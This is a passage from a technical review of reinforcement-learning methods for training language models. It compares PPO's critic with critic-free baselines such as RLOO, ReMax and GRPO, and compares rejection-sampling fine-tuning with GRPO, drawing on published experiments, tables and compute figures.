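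PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no clipping or probability ratio reduces to what Ahmadian and colleagues call vanilla policy gradient, which still trains a critic as its baseline. Their REINFORCE and RLOO runs have no critic. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's output to the response in the dataset.

| Method | Use of the critic | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
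|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Forecasts and baseline | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, moving average | None | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | None | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | None | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO with four responses per prompt had a higher win rate than PPO, by 10 points on summaries and by 15 and 32 points on dialogue. But the critic seems to explain little of this gap. Switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the critic as a baseline, raised the win rate by 3 to 20 points, while replacing the critic with a moving average raised it by at most 3. RLOO scored 4 to 10 points higher than REINFORCE, though it also had more responses per prompt to learn from.

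The PPO model was also a weak baseline, at least in the Llama experiment, where the gap is largest. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. When a user asked why stretching too hard hurts, the PPO model answered in one short sentence, while the RLOO model explained the cause and suggested stretching gradually. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, which put such short replies at a disadvantage. Something had gone wrong in that PPO run, and better tuning might have prevented it.

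PPO was tried with two learning rates and RLOO with three. The smaller search probably didn't hurt PPO much, because every method ended up with the lowest rate, which was tried for both. Batch size and advantage normalization are more likely to have hurt it, since both made a large difference in the programming experiments of Xu and colleagues.

### Memory and time saved

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, had already measured what removing the critic saves. For each prompt, their method samples one response and generates another by always choosing the most likely token. The second response's reward is the baseline for the first. This removes the critic and four settings that need tuning: the clipping range, $\lambda$, the critic's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch.

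On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO. That is close to the 44% of memory the critic took up in the earlier example of four networks of this size. According to the *ReMax* code repository, without moving optimizer data to CPU memory, PPO ran out of memory on four 80-gigabyte GPUs, while ReMax could handle a batch of 104. With that data in CPU memory, the largest batches were 120 for PPO and 160 for ReMax.

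ReMax also ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, taking 1.8 hours for one pass over the data instead of 2.9. DPO took 1.4 hours, so ReMax was only about 30% slower, even though it samples during training and DPO doesn't.

ReMax's speed advantage over PPO depends on short responses. In Li and colleagues' estimate, a PPO step consists of one round of generation and two network updates, while a ReMax step consists of two rounds of generation and one update. ReMax is therefore faster only when generating a response takes less time than updating the critic. In the mathematics runs from *Unlocking the Critic*, generation took longer, so ReMax would have been slower than PPO. RLOO and GRPO avoid the problem because they train on every response they use as a baseline.

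The evidence on quality is more limited. ReMax raised a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 92.8% to 94.8%, but Li and colleagues lacked the computing resources to tune PPO for the same test.

### How poorly critics predict

If PPO works best when it hardly uses the critic's forecasts, the forecasts may be bad. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VinePPO* on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each of its own partial solutions 256 times, used the share of correct answers as the true value of that point in the solution, and compared these values with the critic's forecasts.

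The critic was well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for. This was between 0.7 and 0.9. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic identified the best one barely more often than chance for most of the training run. Its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time.

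These results are compatible. A critic can explain much of the variation in outcomes by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. But assigning credit within a solution depends on how much each step changes the chance of success, and most steps barely change it. If a step raises that chance from 0.80 to 0.82, an error of 0.05 in the critic's estimate before or after the step can reverse the sign of the advantage.

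The critic's forecasts got worse toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memory, while later steps vary more. When they tuned PPO over values of $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1, the best value was again 1.

VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions with estimates from sampled continuations. At each step of a solution, the current policy generates nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value of that point. If three of nine succeed from before a step and six of nine from after it, the step's advantage is one third. This is possible because a program can return to any point in a text by feeding the model the tokens up to that point.

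VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only how the advantages are computed. It reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO with two models on two sets of mathematics problems. Generating the continuations made each training iteration of the 7-billion-parameter model take up to twice as long, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third as many steps and about two thirds of the time.

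So finer credit assignment can help, at least in mathematics, and PPO's difficulty here was with the critic that was supposed to provide it. But the solutions had at most 1,024 tokens. Sampling from every step would take much more compute for an agent that works for an hour, and returning to an earlier step would mean restoring the agent's files and the programs it was running, as well as its text.

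### Repairs for long reasoning

The critic's task is even harder when a model reasons for thousands of tokens. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two fixes in VC-PPO, which Yuan, Yue and colleagues introduced in 2025. The first is to train the critic on its own before the policy starts to change, because a poorly initialized critic produces bad advantage estimates from the beginning.

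The other repair changes the critic's training targets. When $\lambda$ is below 1, these targets include the critic's own later forecasts, so early in a long response the critic is trained mostly on forecasts that may be wrong. VC-PPO sets $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets but can still use a lower value for the policy's advantages.

VAPO, also from 2025, adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the response. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the length and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.998 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for 10,000. At both lengths, the estimate based entirely on the actual outcome gets about 14% of the weight at the first token. That share is less than 0.01% with $\alpha=0.1$ and about 51% with $\alpha=1.5$, so a larger $\alpha$ means less reliance on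 the critic.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from 2025, successfully used plain PPO to apply reinforcement learning directly to base models. Wei and colleagues list it among critic-based work with strong results relative to GRPO. Its success is evidence that critics don't always fail on reasoning tasks, but it doesn't show that the critic was necessary.

Shan and colleagues compared VC-PPO, which uses the repaired critic, with the simpler baselines GRPO and RLOO, applying the same PPO-style update to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over six mathematics tests, VC-PPO scored 50.4%, GRPO 50.2% and RLOO 49.9%. VC-PPO improved faster at first, but its lead had almost disappeared by the end of training. On this evidence, a repaired critic works about as well as a group baseline in mathematics but needs more compute.

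### Why batch size changes the winner

Wei and colleagues argue that comparisons like these depend on the number of attempts in each update, which most papers never vary. They varied this number, the task, and the reliance on the critic across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same objective to update the policy but computed advantages differently.

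Some tasks were standard control problems, in which a small network swings up a pendulum or makes a simulated robot called HalfCheetah run. The language models were a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved mathematics problems in up to 4,096 tokens and a 4-billion-parameter one that worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

Their explanation starts from the direction of the gradient, because optimizers such as Adam largely ignore its length. A gradient estimated from a batch can point the wrong way because the sample is noisy, or because the method is biased. Wei and colleagues describe the bias by the alignment $c$, which is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one. An alignment of 1 means that the method is right on average. They describe the noise by the noise scale $\nu$, the variance of the gradient from one attempt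 divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

With few attempts, the noise scale matters most. As the batch grows, the noise averages out and the cosine approaches its upper limit, $c$. A critic can reduce the noise, but it lowers the alignment when the advantages rely on its wrong predictions. Without division by the standard deviation, subtracting GRPO's group mean leaves the average direction unchanged, so the alignment is 1.

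Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 400, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,600. These made-up numbers give the following cosines.

| Attempts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

PPO and GRPO perform equally well with batches of about 1,730 attempts. If PPO relied less on its critic, its alignment might rise to 0.95 and its noise scale to 1,000, and GRPO would then need batches of about 4,550 to match it. In both cases, an experiment that tested only batches of 512 would show PPO to be better, while one that tested only batches of 16,384 would show GRPO to be better.

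Wei and colleagues checked the formula in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula's predictions had a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every measurement after early training. The critic usually reduced the noise, with PPO having the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

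GRPO's noise scale rose with task length, from 144 with 5 actions per attempt to 4,032 with 200 in HalfCheetah. As the noise grew, GRPO needed more attempts per update to overtake PPO. On the pendulum, it overtook PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ at 4 attempts per update when each attempt had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and only at 65,536 when it had 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with $\alpha$ of 0.5 or 1.5 still led at 65,536 attempts per update.

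### The language-model results

The next table gives average test scores for the language models. Before training, the mathematics model scored 20.0% and the terminal agent 18.0%.

| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
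| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1% | not run | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9% | not run | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9% | not run | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In mathematics, PPO's lead over GRPO was clearest with very small batches, which few developers would use. With four attempts per update, GRPO had only two attempts at each of two problems, and it learned nothing from a problem when both attempts succeeded or both failed. With 256 attempts per update, the best version of PPO was less than a point ahead. With 1,024, GRPO tied with the versions of PPO that relied less on the critic and beat the one that relied on it heavily.

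For the agent, PPO's lead was larger and persisted at larger batch sizes. It was up to 5.9 points at 512 attempts per update and disappeared at 2,048. According to Wei and colleagues, VAPO and another critic-based method used batches of 512 and 128, sizes at which a critic still helped their agent. The results in those papers may be correct for their own experiments without showing that a critic is better in general.

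Training with a critic used compute more efficiently when computing budgets were small. With 128 attempts per update and $\alpha=0.5$, PPO scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9%. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours spent pretraining the critic, which all the agent's PPO runs shared. Adding all 50 to this run gives 141, still well under half of GRPO's total. Both figures also exclude the processors that ran the terminals. Their use would grow roughly with the number of attempts, so including it would add more to GRPO's total than to PPO's.

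At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. GRPO no longer needed a critic to reduce the noise, but PPO still used compute to train one.

The agent results come from a single training run for each combination of method and batch size. Wei and colleagues repeated the evaluation, so their margins of error cover variation in testing each finished model but not variation between training runs. The second kind of variation seems to matter, since one comparison came out differently on two sets of tasks. On the test, PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ and 512 attempts per update scored almost as well as GRPO with 2,048, as if the critic had made up for the missing three quarters of the attempts. But on 500 held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, the same PPO model scored 62.3% and the GRPO model scored 70.8%.

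The explanation based on alignment and noise also has stronger support in the control tasks than in the language models. The control tasks used tiny networks, and each update used only fresh attempts and a step of fixed length. The language models used Adam and trained partly on attempts from slightly older policies. Their results follow the same pattern, but Wei and colleagues did not measure whether alignment and noise caused it.

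In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of PPO with $\alpha=1.5$, which agrees with both earlier studies of $\lambda$. A critic can therefore be useful even when it serves only as a baseline. Unlike the group mean, this baseline can change during an attempt.

### Critics for long and expensive attempts

Developers training agents have a new reason to want a critic, because each attempt takes a lot of compute. In the terminal experiments, generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. Several methods from 2026 are meant to make critics easier to use or more accurate, so that models learn more from each attempt.

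GRPO cannot compute an advantage until it has several attempts at the same task, so in a group of 16, one slow attempt can delay the other 15. Hou, Li and colleagues address this in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. A critic can provide the baseline for a single attempt, so training doesn't have to wait for a group. Wei and colleagues also gave PPO one attempt per task. A batch of 128 attempts covered 128 tasks under PPO but 8 under GRPO, which used groups of 16. Some of PPO's lead over GRPO might have come from this variety, although their gradient measurements in mathematics and the control tasks suggest that group size made little difference to PPO.

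Training on single attempts still requires memory for the critic. Another 2026 method, SAPO, uses less by having the critic share most of its network with the policy. OpenAI's researchers stopped sharing the network in 2020 because early critic updates could damage the policy, so SAPO probably needs some protection against the same problem.

A critic also has to judge an unfinished solution without having solved the problem. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison's *Le Critique* gives the critic information that the policy does not have, such as a reference solution. Comparing a half-finished proof with a correct one is much easier than predicting whether it will succeed. Using the critic's estimate as a baseline does not bias the policy's gradient, provided that the extra information is independent of the policy's next choice, given the text so far. A reference solution written in advance meets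 this condition.

Wei and colleagues gave their critics the answer and a solution for mathematics problems, and the grading tests for terminal tasks. To measure the effect of this extra information, they also trained a mathematics critic without it. At the last token of a response, the critic with the extra information explained 97% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 53% for the critic without it. Yet the two resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on the validation problems and 0.3 points on the test average. This may be partly because the two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, and accuracy gained only at the end does little to help evaluate earlier steps.

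*Best Practice Critic Optimization*, by Qi, Zhou and Lee, addresses the problem of a critic that trains on its own errors. Wei and colleagues cite it for privileged information and for training the critic on actual outcomes, with $\lambda=1$, while using a different $\lambda$ for the policy. VC-PPO made the same separation for long reasoning.

Shan and colleagues think the usual kind of critic has a more basic limit because it makes each forecast in one pass through the network. Some value functions need more steps of computation than a network of fixed depth can perform in one pass, and a larger network of the same kind does not remove this limit. The argument concerns worst cases, and ordinary mathematics problems may not be among them. But the researchers also trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict a fixed policy's success. The larger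 critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between runs of the same size.

The alternative critic, GenAC, is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution, then scores it from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a stronger model is more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly. Training rewards the critic for scores close to the actual outcome. This training was necessary because even GPT-5 made poor forecasts when it was only prompted.

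GenAC's critics improved with size and varied less between runs. They identified the best of eight possible next steps only 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. On problems like those in training, the mean squared error fell from 0.067 to 0.053, which reduced the typical error from 26 percentage points to 23. The improvement was larger on less familiar problems, and the error fell by about half on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

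The policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on the six mathematics tests, 1.7 points more than GRPO. More than four fifths of that gain came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems. But Shan and colleagues found the same advantage when they repeated the training with other random seeds, so it is probably real. Each iteration required about 2.1 times the computing resources of standard PPO, because the critic had to write its reasoning for every segment of every response. The researchers tested GenAC only on mathematics. An agent's attempts take more computation to generate, which makes better forecasts from the critic more valuable, but the critic would also have to read and reason about much longer transcripts.

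## Experiments that compare rejection sampling with reinforcement learning

RLOO and GRPO drop the critic but learn from both good and bad attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Meta used in 2023 for its Llama 2 chat models, discards the bad ones. With fresh samples, discarding the bad attempts should change only the noise in the gradient, not its average. But in experiments, the gap between the two approaches has ranged from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points.

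### DeepSeek's early comparison

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in early 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on 776,000 worked examples, then ran GRPO on about 144,000 of the questions, sampling 64 answers to each and scoring them with a learned reward model. GRPO raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also raised accuracy from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that the GRPO questions did not cover.

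Newer models have since passed these scores. The researchers also compared training methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the model. One run fine-tuned it on correct answers sampled once, from the starting model. Another used correct answers sampled from the current model as it trained. The two did about equally well at first, when the current model was still close to the starting one. Later, the run with fresh samples did clearly better, and GRPO outperformed both.

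The researchers attributed GRPO's lead to how it weights answers, penalizing bad ones and rewarding some good ones more than others. But GRPO's scores came from a reward model, while the fine-tuning runs used a simple check of the final answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the lead came from penalizing bad answers.

They also sampled many answers per question from the 7-billion-parameter model. After GRPO, the most common answer was right more often, but the share of questions with at least one right answer did not increase. GRPO seemed to make the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve.

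### A near tie with fresh samples

Xiong and colleagues made a more even comparison in 2025. Every method sampled answers from the current model, a program checked every answer, and the researchers tuned each method separately. Each training round used 1,024 problems from a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. For RAFT and GRPO, the model answered each problem four times. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

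| Method | Learns from wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8% | not run |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, scored within a point of GRPO on both models and higher than PPO. It beat plain RAFT by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama, so correcting for slightly old samples mattered more than switching from RAFT++ to GRPO. The gain depended on clipping, since RAFT with the ratio alone did worse than plain RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that clipping rarely took effect and could be dropped. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the rare cases matter because that is when the policy has moved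 furthest from the model that generated the samples.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but it slowed down when the policy's entropy had settled at a low level, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit on PPO's ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the entropy steadier on the Llama model, and RAFT++ then did better late in training, still without learning from any wrong answers.

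The researchers also tested why GRPO outperformed plain REINFORCE, again on the Llama model. Their REINFORCE gave each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1, so a problem with four wrong answers produced four penalties. Skipping such problems helped most. Skipping problems with four correct answers helped little, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing. REINFORCE without either kind of problem scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, level with GRPO.

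They concluded from this that GRPO's main strength is that it ignores prompts with no correct answer. One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives every answer zero weight when all four are wrong, yet making only that change to REINFORCE did not increase its reward. The explanation also cannot account for GRPO's small lead over RAFT++, which ignores those prompts too.

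### A large gap with the same prompts and checker

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether rejection sampling could match GRPO given the same data. The task was a synthetic puzzle about lists of integers. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median (652). A program can check every answer exactly.

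Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on each of three prompt sets: 100 easy prompts, 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved at least once but not every time in eight attempts. For rejection sampling, the base model answered each prompt 192 times before training, and fine-tuning used every distinct correct answer. GRPO ran for 300 steps, generating eight new answers to each of eight prompts at every step. Both methods therefore had 19,200 samples on the easy and mixed sets, but rejection sampling had only 14,016 on the curated set.

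Chaudhry tuned rejection sampling with 27 training runs that varied the learning rate and number of passes, but used a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO. Chaudhry then ran each combination of method and prompt set three times with different random seeds. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, on which the model scored 67.3% before this training.

| Method | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
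|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, one batch of samples | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | not run | not run | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| GRPO's lead over one batch | 8.4 points | 9.2 points | 10.9 points |

Of the three comparisons, Chaudhry registered only the 10.9-point one before training. The other two came after the test results were known, but they are useful because both methods had the same number of samples.

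Chaudhry had also predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage. GRPO ignores groups with identical rewards, so it may do well simply because it selects prompts of medium difficulty. But rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed ones. That drop is too small to show that curation hurts, because rerunning the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

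In the three-round version, each new round sampled from the model trained in the previous round. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The gain is uncertain because it is close to the variation between machines and the three-round version also took more training steps.

GRPO's longer answers put it at a disadvantage here, because an answer that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens scored zero. Counting all of rejection sampling's cut-off answers as right and all of GRPO's as wrong would still leave GRPO 6.0 to 7.8 points ahead. On a separate set of harder problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers were cut off, so Chaudhry drew no conclusion from those results.

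Most of the improvement was in reliability. When the models sampled answers at random, GRPO raised the chance that a single attempt was right from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98% of them and the GRPO models about 96%. These results agree with DeepSeek's finding on sampling many answers.

Rejection sampling also raised the success rate of single random attempts to between 51% and 54%. This gain is hard to attribute to better reasoning, because a control run using GRPO with a reward for stating an answer clearly, whether right or wrong, reached 60.3%.

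The experiment used one synthetic task and one 4-billion-parameter model, with three runs per condition. Its form of rejection sampling was fairly weak and barely improved on the untrained model. Hard prompts made up a third of the mixed set but produced only 595 of its 7,961 training examples, because Chaudhry kept every correct answer. Limiting the number of examples per prompt might have narrowed the gap with reinforcement learning.

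### Fresh samples explain part of the difference

RAFT++ nearly tied with GRPO, while Chaudhry's rejection sampling lost by 8 to 11 points. The two experiments differ in how often the model produced new samples, the number of prompts, and the type of task. The failures that rejection sampling discards may also have mattered more in one experiment than in the other. The evidence suggests that old samples and discarded failures both contributed to the difference in results. There is less evidence that task difficulty was a separate cause.

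Xiong and colleagues' model generated new answers in every round, whereas Chaudhry's base model generated all its answers before training started, and the three-round version sampled new ones only twice more. DeepSeek's comparison, which used the same model and questions, shows that when the answers are sampled can affect the results. Reusing old samples also fixes each prompt's share of the training examples, so hard prompts supply few examples however much the model improves.

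Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate case in *RL in Name Only?*, training only on correct answers but sampling them from the current model. On GSM8K, two small Qwen models trained this way came within about four points of GRPO. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.6%, compared with 71.4% for GRPO, so a large gap can appear even when the answers come from the current model.

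*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) removed fresh samples and failures from GRPO in separate experiments. The models had to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. Replacing GRPO with offline DPO, which learns from failures, but only those in a fixed dataset, lowered performance by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.7 at 14 billion. Much of the drop in the small model came from broken output, since only 43% of its answers after DPO contained a readable choice. The change of loss function may also have contributed, so the figures do not isolate the value of fresh samples.

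The most direct test, which Chaudhry did not run, would be to repeat the experiment with new samples at every step while still training only on correct answers. The number of prompts might also matter, since Chaudhry's model saw the same 100 or fewer throughout, while Xiong and colleagues could draw on hundreds of thousands.

### What failed attempts add

Venkatkrishna and colleagues' other experiment compared GRPO with a version of RAFT that used fresh samples and the same number of gradient updates. GRPO chose the right program more often, by about 12.6 points at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, RAFT's training reward leveled off or fell, while GRPO's kept rising. RAFT cost less, at about $13 per training step for the largest model compared with $37 for GRPO. Some of the gap in accuracy may come from formatting, because GRPO subtracted a point for badly formatted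 answers, while RAFT could only discard them.

In Samineni and colleagues' Countdown experiment, adding wrong answers with negative weights raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 53.6% to 65.9%, closing about two thirds of the gap to GRPO. They describe this combination as a form of supervised fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning never directly lowers the probability of an answer, so the change already restores an important part of reinforcement learning. The results also varied by model. On Countdown, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 44.0% when trained on correct answers alone and 37.7% with GRPO, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored about the same with either method.

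Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* and trained models only on their wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, generating eight new answers to each, and counted a test problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts was right.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
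|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Only correct answers | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Only wrong answers | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

Training only on wrong answers nearly matched GRPO when the model had one attempt per problem, and it preserved the variety of answers that helps when the model has many attempts. It also kept the policy's entropy close to the original model's, while training only on correct answers made entropy drop quickly. The MATH results are more reliable than the AIME results because AIME has so few problems.

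Zhu and colleagues explain this by how training changes the scores of individual tokens. Rewarding a correct answer raises the scores of the tokens it used and lowers the scores of every alternative, including tokens that would have led to other correct answers. Penalizing a wrong answer lowers the scores of its tokens and raises those of the alternatives roughly in proportion to how likely they already were.

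This explains the effect of a single sample, but with truly fresh samples the average update is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from noise or from how the optimizer responds to it. If correct and wrong answers have gradients of similar size, training only on whichever kind the model produces more often is noisier.

This account would also explain why penalizing prompts with only wrong answers hurt Xiong and colleagues' Llama model, which started at 13%, while penalties alone worked well for Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model, which started at 63% on MATH. Samineni and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on failures. Its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 76.0% on GSM8K but was 0% on Countdown, where it had solved almost nothing before training. Starting accuracy is not the whole explanation, since their 0.5-billion-parameter model also began near zero on GSM8K and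 still reached 55.3%.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models and found that each did better with both correct and wrong answers than with either kind alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved with either kind alone, but by less. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either alone. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without reasoning when trained only on correct answers, and eventually wrote garbled text when trained only on wrong ones. Of the weightings they tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best gave correct answers half their usual weight relative to wrong ones.

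These experiments make it likely that discarding failures accounts for some of Chaudhry's gap. The closest evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, another model Zhu and colleagues trained and a further-trained relative of the one Chaudhry used. Training it on fresh correct answers did not improve it, while GRPO and training on wrong answers both raised its accuracy on MATH to about 94%. But the model could already reason well in one mode, and Zhu and colleagues were teaching it to do so in another that normally skips long reasoning. Rewarding its usual short answers may have made that ability harder to bring out.

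Failures can also be useful because some checkers identify wrong answers more reliably than right ones. A program that fails a unit test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be faulty, so a rejection filter may keep many faulty programs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, trained only on answers that failed such checks. Models trained this way solved more code, logic and mathematics problems within a given number of attempts than models trained with the comparison methods.

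Results for agents are similar, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. In *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, GRPO outperformed RAFT++. RAFT++'s entropy fell from 0.057 to 0.010, while GRPO's settled near 0.025. Clipping was equally rare in both, so a difference in clipping frequency can't be the explanation. However, no experiment separated the effect of training on failed attempts from the other differences between the methods.

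Rejection sampling doesn't always reduce variety more than reinforcement learning does. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains models to shorten formal proofs. Reinforcement learning gave strong results when the model had one attempt, while three rounds of rejection sampling gave strong results when it had 32 attempts. Three rounds may have left the model closer to its original distribution than a long run of updates on fresh samples would.

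### Whether difficulty widens the gap

In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO outperformed rejection sampling mainly on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of them, compared with 23% to 30% after rejection sampling and 41% to 58% after GRPO. On easy problems, every method scored between 92% and 97%, which left little room for a difference.

Across experiments, GRPO's advantage does not consistently grow with difficulty. Countdown was harder than GSM8K for Samineni and colleagues' models, but only one of their Qwen models did much better on it with GRPO than with training on correct answers alone. In Venkatkrishna and colleagues' experiments, the gap between RAFT and GRPO was smallest on the hardest comparisons, where the wrong programs passed most of their tests. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% with RAFT and 66.8% with GRPO.

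Rejection sampling works less well on problems the model rarely solves, and so does GRPO. *OptProver* (2026), a system for proving theorems, gained most from its first round of sampling and fine-tuning, and less from each later round as the remaining problems got harder. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) reports modest gains from the same kind of loop on simulated scientific discovery, in environments where the model could already succeed. A lighter version of the loop, which trained a 27-billion-parameter model only on its own successes for two rounds, gained 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

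## What had to be added back to GRPO

GRPO did better than rejection sampling in most of these experiments, but it needed repairs when developers used it on larger models and longer answers. Early in 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. According to *DAPO* (2025), their model scored 30% on AIME 2024, while a version DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point scored 47%. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details. Several teams then published repaired versions of GRPO. Most of these change only one or two terms of the formula, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026).

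### Length and difficulty

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, and each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that both divisions distort the gradient.

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets two answers right. One right answer and one wrong answer have 200 tokens each, and the other two have 800 each. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so GRPO's advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The table shows the resulting weight of each token, multiplied by 1,000.

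| Answer | Tokens | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 200 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Right, long | 800 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, long | 800 | −1.25 | −0.5 |

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so if one wrong answer is four times as long as another, each of its tokens receives a quarter of the penalty. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. The REINFORCE gradient does not have this bias, because it multiplies the log-probability of the whole response by the advantage.

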